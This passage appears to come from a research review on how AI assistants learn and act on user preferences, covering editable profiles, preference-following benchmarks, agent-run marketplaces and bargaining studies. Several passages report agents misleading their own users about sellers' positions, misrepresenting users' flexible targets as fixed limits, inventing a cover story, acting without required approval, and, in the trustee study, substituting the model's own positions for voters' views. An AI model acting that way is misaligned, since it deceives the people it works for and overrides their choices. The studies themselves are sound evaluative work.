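For real people, the learned rules and the weighted sum were almost equally accurate, so accuracy couldn't show which one described their thinking. The curves suggested that, for one participant, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and that the years of life a transplant would add mattered only for patients with no dependents. The weighted sum captured neither pattern, yet it was only two percentage points less accurate for this participant.

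The researchers could check the explanation as well as the prediction for simulated people. One simulated person gave a patient a point for waiting more than six years, and the learned curve rose in the right place. Nobody has made a comparable check for the real participants, and Cousins and colleagues call for user studies. They also concede that people sometimes violate the model's assumptions, for example by changing their choice when the order of two options is swapped. The model may then describe how someone would like to decide rather than how they actually decide.

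### Whether users correct the list

If 88.5% of entries are accurate, a list of twenty contains 2.3 mistakes on average. If mistakes are independent, about 9% of such lists have none. Someone has to find the mistakes in the other lists, and how often users try is largely unknown. Guo and colleagues don't report how many people open their list of interests or change it. If one user in ten opened it and corrected four out of five mistakes, corrections would remove 8% of all mistakes. The other 90% of users would get no benefit from being able to read the list.

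Users who do read the list may accept things that aren't true. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving each of his students what looked like an individual personality sketch. All the sketches were identical, but the students rated them about 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. People can also accept false reports of their choices. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen that face.

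These experiments didn't involve AI assistants, but they make users' approval weaker evidence that a preference model is accurate. When 29 of 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's written rules represented them, some may have been approving rules that would suit almost anyone. Meta's users rejected more than a tenth of their entries, so they weren't accepting everything, but without planted false entries nobody can tell how many mistakes they missed. Mistakes should be easier to see in precise entries. A thrifty traveller would probably object to "will pay €60 to avoid a stop" but accept "likes to travel comfortably", as almost any traveller would.

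Some evidence suggests that edits improve results. In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), two computer scientists edited user profiles in a search tool for research papers and got better results across 45 queries. They were experts working in a study, so their results are weak evidence of how an ordinary user would cope.

Results from Instagram are mixed. People who had added at least one interest liked 11.55% of recommended videos that matched an added interest and 9.90% of other recommendations. They also gave the matching videos a much better ratio of positive to negative feedback, but they skipped slightly more of them within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. People may add interests they wish they had, or the system may have chosen poor videos on those subjects. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't separate these explanations.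 A developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether edits helped, depending on whether they measured likes or viewing time.

### Whether the system follows the list

A user can correct a profile without changing what the system does. Mamie and van den Bergh rewrote a profile that favoured romantic comedies so that it favoured crime thrillers. Predicted ratings rose for romance and action films as well as crime films. Crime films moved up an average of only 3.9 places out of 330, which could be due to chance. They also altered the model's internal representation of the user until a test classified the user as a crime fan with near certainty, but the rankings barely changed.

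Edits can even backfire. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies" to film profiles. These edits moved unwanted films down slightly in a system where a language model scored each film, but moved them up in one that ranked films by how closely their descriptions resembled the profile. This is probably because mentioning mysteries makes a profile more similar to mystery films, even when the user doesn't want them. A travel assistant that searched by resemblance could show more hostels after a user wrote "no hostels".

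Meta avoids this by storing users' edits separately from its own inferences and giving the edits priority. On average, users saw a matching video later the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. In a randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues switched off three components that act on added interests: one searches for matching videos, one raises their ranking and one reserves places for them near the top. The share of added interests matched the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points. Removing an interest is harder to enforce. A stronger filter reduced the reappearance of unwanted subjects by 11.8%, which implies that the original filter was letting some through.

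### Language models that ignore stated preferences

An assistant that runs on a language model usually receives preferences as text and may overlook them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which tests whether models follow a preference the user expressed earlier in the conversation. In one example, a user mentions disliking jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, separated by unrelated conversation. Each preference is expressed in three ways, some direct and some indirect. After ten turns, most of the models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

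The next table shows results for requests about restaurants while travelling, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder worked so well after ten turns that forgetting can't have been the main problem there. Models often had the information but didn't use it unless told to. After 300 turns, only o1-preview still benefited from it. PrefEval deliberately uses requests whose typical answers would break the user's preference, so its scores exaggerate how often users would run into the problem in everyday use.

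*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could keep up with preferences that change. Its benchmark, PersonaMem, contains more than 180 conversation histories for 20 invented people. A model reads a history and picks the best of four replies to a new request, so guessing scores 25%. The best models of early 2025 scored around 50%. They scored 60% to 70% when they had to recall facts or follow how a preference had changed, but only 30% to 50% when they had to use the person's current situation in a new reply.

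Newer models have the same trouble to a lesser degree. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested recall and action separately for 1,000 invented preferences. In its example, an assistant learns of a peanut allergy while polishing an email. It can state the allergy when asked, but later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99.3% of directly stated preferences, yet even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they recalled. They did worst on preferences about health and therapy, where a mistake could do the most harm. A memory program that extracts short facts from conversations raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 16.3% to 54.6%, which suggests that a concise record is easier to act on.

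*Leto* (2026), a memory system that includes a short standing profile of the user, produced some of the latest PrefEval results in November 2026. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, it delivered the user's preference to the model 84% of the time, and the model followed 64% of the preferences it received, so both steps succeeded in about 54% of cases. Other memory systems delivered the preference 12% to 69% of the time, and models followed 32% to 56% of those they received.

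Preferences about how an assistant should act seem particularly hard to enforce. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested preferences about working style, such as whether an assistant should ask before taking a step. Models followed these less well than preferences about how a reply should read, and giving a model the right preference didn't reliably override its default behavior. *HabitusMem* found that even a perfectly accurate profile didn't ensure success on tasks that required software tools. For example, a travel assistant might know that its user wants to approve every payment and still pay for a hotel without asking.

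Models can also apply preferences where they don't belong. Someone who likes jokes and emojis in chat probably doesn't want them in a visa application. *BenchPreS* (2026) measured how often models applied a stored preference when it was appropriate and when it wasn't. GPT-5.2 applied it in 87% of appropriate cases and 41% of inappropriate ones. Gemini 3 Pro applied it in 89% and 86%, so it barely distinguished between them. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a memory made some models overdo personalisation more and others less. Telling models more forcefully to follow the profile could therefore stop them ignoring preferences but make them misapply preferences more often.

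Systems with structured preference models can avoid part of this problem by using a program, rather than the language model, to enforce hard rules. GUIDE does this by removing every option that breaks one. But a program can enforce only what it can check, so someone or something still has to interpret a preference for a "relaxed" connection.

### Incomparable values and missing reasons

Some philosophers and computer scientists object that even an accurate and well-enforced model of this kind would omit much of what people care about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a utility function ranks every pair of options even though some values may have no common scale, and that preferences leave out the meaning of the values behind them.

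Suppose a traveller can't decide whether it would be better to chair Thursday's conference in Lisbon or attend a friend's wedding at home, and a €20 increase in the speaker's fee doesn't settle it. If the traveller regarded the two as equal, the extra €20 would tip the choice towards the conference. The two are therefore incomparable for this traveller, at least for now. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it must rank the conference above, below or level with the wedding.

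The objection about reasons applies to written rules too. "Always books an aisle seat" could reflect a bad knee, a fear of feeling trapped or a wish to leave quickly. These reasons lead to different choices when the only seat left is by the window with extra legroom. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions, preference rankings and unstructured text all have trouble separating values from other signals. They propose "thick models of value", with enough structure to distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and to apply those values to new situations. On this view, a list of rules in plain English is readable but lacks the necessary structure.

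One reply is to use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The assistant keeps a set W of all the weights the user would accept as reasonable:

a beats b if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every set of weights in W, and u(a) > u(b) for at least one

Suppose a traveller can't put an exact price on avoiding a stop, but considers anything from €20 to €60 reasonable. Of two dawn flights, A (€180, with a stop) is better if avoiding a stop is worth less than €30, and C (€210, direct) is better if it is worth more, so the assistant can't rank them. A third dawn flight, direct for €225, is worse than C whatever avoiding a stop is worth. The assistant can discard it and let the traveller choose between A and C. Conditional preference networks also leave some pairs of options unranked.

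Methods based on minimax regret keep a similar set of weights, but they treat it as uncertainty that questions can reduce. If the user has no exact price in mind, more questions will only annoy them or lead them to invent answers. The assistant could test for this by changing one fare by a few euros. If the user is still undecided, it should probably stop asking and present the options.

Partial orders leave users with more decisions. If 100 options had random, independent scores on two incomparable values, there would be about five, on average, that no other option would beat on both values. With three values, there would be about 14 that no other option would beat on all three. Most travellers trade stops against money, even if reluctantly, so an assistant can use weights for ordinary flights and leave only a few large questions unranked, such as whether to miss the wedding.

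A preference model can also store the reasons for each preference. An entry could read "aisle seat, because of a knee operation in March", which would let the assistant ask in the autumn whether the knee has healed. *PersonaTree* (2026) offers modest evidence that this helps. When a language model received each preference together with the observations behind it, instead of as separate notes, a rating of how well its replies matched the user's preferences rose from 3.61 to 3.91. But models in PersonaMem were far better at recalling why a preference had changed (72% on average) than at recommending something that fitted the person's current preferences (43%). Stored reasons can also be wrong, like those given by the people who defended a photograph they had rejected.

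### Testing real profiles with planted mistakes

A travel service could compare how well a readable model and an opaque one, built from the same records, predict ordinary bookings. To test whether the readable model also describes how people decide, the service should include unfamiliar choices, such as between one stop and two for someone who has only chosen between one stop and none.

To measure how well users correct their lists, it could add a few entries from strangers' profiles to each list, with users' consent, and keep those entries out of real bookings. It would record how many users opened the list and how many of the strangers' entries they removed. If users accepted 88% of their own entries and 60% of strangers', approval would raise the odds that an entry was true by only about half.

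Whether the assistant obeys the profile is the easiest of the three to test, because the test doesn't require anyone's attention. The service can copy a profile, change one entry and rerun old requests. If it changes "avoids stops" to "doesn't mind stops", some flights should change, but hotels generally shouldn't. Researchers should count both the bookings that wrongly stayed the same and the ones that changed for no good reason.

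The service could then randomly give some users a profile they can edit, others one they can only read, and the rest no visible profile. If users who could edit had fewer cancellations and complaints than those who could only read, editing would be worth the effort. If only the few people who made edits did better, the assistant would need to point out doubtful entries to everyone else, perhaps by asking about one just before a booking that depends on it.

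## How well agents represent people after a short interview

A travel assistant may serve its user badly when it bargains with someone else, even if it has an accurate profile of the user and follows it. To negotiate a lower hotel price, for example, it must decide what to give up in return, perhaps after five minutes of conversation with the user. Optimists think five minutes is enough because a capable model can infer the user's other preferences, while sceptics think small gaps in what the assistant knows become expensive once it spends real money.

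### What a negotiating agent needs

*When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons why people still couldn't leave even the renewal of a phone contract to software. Agents knew too little about their users and the subject of the negotiation. They treated each negotiation as a one-off, although people's preferences change over weeks or months. Users were also unwilling to give up control to agents whose reasoning they didn't understand.

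Language models have removed much of the first obstacle. Baarslag and colleagues expected experts to write a formal description of each subject before an agent could negotiate about it, but models can now negotiate a hotel rate or the price of a bicycle in ordinary language. Agents can also question users during a negotiation, as Baarslag and colleagues recommended, and researchers can estimate when an answer is worth the interruption. The other two obstacles remain, because models often miss changes in what a user wants and people are reluctant to let an agent act alone.

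The paper also warns that people care about more than the terms of a deal. It cites research that found that whether people accept an agreement also depends on how it makes them feel about themselves, whether the other side listened, and how it affects the relationship. For example, an agent might negotiate €20 off a room in a family-run guesthouse in a way that leaves the traveller embarrassed to arrive.

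### A marketplace run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded people's own belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became the instructions for a Claude agent, which posted listings and haggled with the other agents on the company's Slack. The agents never checked with their users, even to confirm a deal.

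The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. They rated individual deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had matched his taste but didn't know he had no use for a second board, and he had no chance to stop the purchase. Another agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house.

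The bargaining style people requested made little difference to prices. One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice because he would be trading with coworkers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. The prices people named in the interview therefore seem to have mattered more than the style they requested, though people with more valuable things to sell would also name higher prices.

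Price is also the wrong measure of how well an agent represented the participant who wanted to seem nice. If his agent sold a colleague something at a low price, it was doing what he had asked. Anthropic reports how instructions affected sales and prices, but not whether friendly instructions improved people's relationships with their colleagues.

### Separating the interview from the bargaining

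Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, including the one that determined the real exchanges, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. All four copies used the same interviews and instructions, so any difference in results between the models must come from how each model used that information.

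| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. The price gaps are large given that half of all items sold for $12 or less. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

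Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. But the survey was too small to show that users were indifferent. Even if 70% of all users preferred the Opus results, a test with 28 people would detect this only about half the time.

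These participants could at least compare several sets of results. If an assistant pays €120 for a room that a better assistant would have got for €100, the traveller sees only the €120 price and may be satisfied. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent bargained, though it may still show whether the agent chose the right kind of room.

The price gaps are evidence about bargaining skill, but they don't show whether ten minutes of questions is enough, because nobody had a longer interview or none at all. The additional deals are harder to interpret, because Opus may have been either more persuasive or better at recognising what its user would like from the same few notes.

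The participants were also unusually favourable to the experiment. They were volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and were spending money they had been given on goods from colleagues. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, and the others may have been less happy with their deals. Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected group and says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A traveller paying €900 for a non-refundable holiday would instead be dealing with companies that have an incentive to exploit gaps in the agent's instructions.

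### Keeping control

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied how much control people want to keep. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips. The researchers set how much the chips were worth to each player. Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate made the move, and the player couldn't veto it. Players decided at each turn whether to use the help. All three kinds used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

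If they played again, 44% of participants said they would want the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. Yet groups did best when they had access to a delegate. Zhu and colleagues scored each group by the share of the possible gains from trade it achieved. Groups without AI averaged 0.537. Access to a delegate added 0.084, access to a coach 0.026 and access to an adviser 0.006.

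The preference for advisers is clear, but the evidence for an advantage of delegates is only suggestive (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help). Another limitation is that the groups without AI came from an earlier study, although Zhu and colleagues checked that its recruitment, pay and rules were the same.

The delegate may have done better because players couldn't make its offers smaller. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and more often made the trade smaller than larger. Most players who consulted the coach ignored its advice. Zhu and colleagues point out that small, even trades can build trust, which the game didn't reward. Players also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model used more than ten of them, which left less time to consider the advice. A traveller looking at a hotel's offer would usually have more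 time.

The researchers assigned the values, so the experiment shows what an agent can do when it already knows what people want. After a short interview, an agent might make the same bold trades based on wrong guesses. One of Zhu and colleagues' proposals would reduce that risk by having the agent hold each deal briefly and complete it unless the user objected. But a user who felt obliged to check every deal would lose most of the benefit of delegating.

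### Talking to the agent during the negotiation

A short interview may be enough if the agent can ask more questions later. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 runs with eight language models and seven bargaining games. Some agents had only a written description of their user's preferences. Others could talk to a user simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra, which responded in one of three ways.

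| User's involvement | Payout compared with a written description |
|---|---|
| Replies only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |
| Takes part in an opening conversation, then leaves it to the agent | +7.0% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% |

An opening interview appears to capture half the benefit of staying involved, but the higher payouts can't come from knowing more about what the user wanted, because the written description already contained the user's full preferences. The users probably encouraged their agents to bargain harder. Agents with a fully involved user generally conceded in smaller steps, and in some games they opened with more ambitious offers.

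The results across games support this reading. Payouts rose by 36% in a game about a single price but barely changed in two games in which each side valued several items differently, where knowing the user's preferences matters most. In those two games, agents that learned the preferences by asking did about as well as agents given them in writing. This is encouraging for interviews, but the simulated users knew exactly what each item was worth to them, which few travellers do.

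Consulting the user also helps only if the agent reports accurately. In 14.3% of the negotiations with a fully involved user, the agent misled that user at least once, according to the language model that reviewed the transcripts. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent pressed its user to accept a deal by claiming the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

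Agents also misrepresented their users to the other side. The share of agents that presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit rose from 2.9% when they worked from a written description to 17.4% when the user was involved. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Neither kind of misrepresentation raised payouts much. A travel assistant that asks its user to approve a hotel's offer should therefore show the hotel's message next to the assistant's summary.

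### Stated preferences and long-term interests

Agents that know what a user has asked for must still decide whether to follow it when it seems unwise. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told voters in Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would be betraying them. (The delegate in the chip game could be either, since the term there only meant that the agent acted alone.)

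Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, which leaves at dawn, on the day before chairing a conference. A delegate books it. A trustee might book a later flight because the traveller will need the sleep. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, turned this difference into a calculation. Their trustee estimates how good each option will be for the person in successive periods and adds up the estimates:

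total utility = Σ αᵗ × (utility in period t)

Here t is 0 for the first period, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose the dawn flight scores 80 on the day of booking and 40 on the day of the conference, while the later flight scores 60 and 70. With α at 0.2, the dawn flight wins 88 to 74. With α at 1, the later flight wins 130 to 120. The choice changes when α is about 0.67, but nobody asked the traveller how much the future should count.

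Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters. Four language models then voted on public policies for each voter, first as delegates who predicted the voter's choice and then as trustees who estimated the policy's effects over up to 30 years. On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustees' votes were generally closer to the expert view than the delegates' votes. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100% among trustees.

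On contested subjects, the trustees moved towards the position that each model took when it had no voter to represent. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was largest for Republican voters. Their votes on contested subjects matched the model's own position 19% of the time with a delegate and 62% with a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%.

The models' own positions also matched the expert view on all five subjects where experts agree, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reached that view by reasoning or defaulted to the positions they already held. Nobody could tell whether a trustee's vote served the voters' interests, because the voters were invented.

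A short interview probably makes this problem worse. An agent that knows little about a person's long-term aims has to guess them, probably from its own defaults. The traveller may have asked for the dawn flight so they could have dinner with a sister in Lisbon. An agent that doubts a request can explain why in a single question and let the user decide, instead of relying on its own guess about the conference.

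### Whether simulated users resemble people

Most of the experiments on how agents should question people used simulated users. Several studies in 2026 compared such users with real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 tasks from a benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulators volunteered more information at the start than people did, cooperated more and objected less when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably.

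*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Changing the language model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well.

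Better prompts may not make simulated users behave like real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users of a search system averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Given one real and one simulated message, a program could identify the simulated one about 88% of the time. Asking the simulator to be terse, or showing it real messages, changed the length but left its sessions almost as easy to recognise.

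These findings cast the most doubt on estimates of how many questions an agent needs. GUIDE, the system that combines a language model with an explicit preference model, came close to the best investment within five turns, but its simulated investors may have said more in each turn than real ones would. Some benchmarks could instead overestimate the number of questions, because their designers told the simulated users to withhold preferences.

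Small differences between methods are also doubtful if changing the simulator can move results by 9 points. Even a large lead may not carry over to real people. With simulated users, CLIPR's written rules clearly beat GATE's plain interviews on kitchen requests. CLIPR kept most of that lead with real people on familiar requests, but almost none on less familiar ones.

Simulated users are least informative about satisfaction and fatigue, since they rate generously and don't get tired. Other results depend less on how users behave. A model that recommends peanuts after learning of an allergy has failed whether the user is real or simulated, and the formula for the value of a question holds for any user whose answers and utilities the assistant has modelled correctly. GATE's five-minute interviews and the experiment that compared people's choices with their written instructions used real people,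 though the agents only predicted answers or chose between lotteries.

### A trial with real trips

A travel service could settle much of this with an experiment on customers who are about to book and pay for their own trips. It would randomly assign each customer no interview or a one-, five- or fifteen-minute interview, and then an agent would book the trip. Every agent would use the same model and have the same access to past bookings. The trips should range from cheap weekends to expensive holidays, because a one-minute interview may be enough for a cheap weekend but not for an expensive holiday.

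Some agents would book at fixed prices and others would negotiate with hotels, to separate the effects of elicitation from those of bargaining. If longer interviews led to better trips at fixed prices, the agents must have learned more about what people wanted. If longer interviews only lowered negotiated prices, the users may have just urged their agents to bargain harder.

The service could also measure directly how much an interview adds. For a random group of users, the agent would prepare two bookings, one based on the user's own interview and one based on a stranger's interview about a similar trip. The user would choose between them without knowing whose interview each was based on. If people chose the booking based on their own interview only 55% of the time, the agent would have learned little from it that it couldn't have learned from a stranger's.

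The researchers should measure the main result after the trip, when people know whether the hotel was quiet and the connection bearable. They shouldn't rely on a satisfaction score alone, because people tend to grow to like whatever they ended up with. They could also record how many people changed the booking while changes were free, whether people let the agent book their next trip, and what better options were on sale at the time. They should count the time spent answering questions against the longer interviews.

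If 80% of people kept their booking after a one-minute interview and 85% did after a five-minute one, the trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would have about thirteen times as many people as took part in Project Deal.

Researchers could run simulated travellers alongside the real ones, as *PRISM-X* (2026) did with users of personalised language models. Each simulated user had the profile of one human participant. In one version, the simulated user ranked that person's actual conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations first. If simulated travellers stopped benefiting after one minute of questions but real ones kept benefiting for fifteen, developers would know not to use simulations to decide how long an interview should be.
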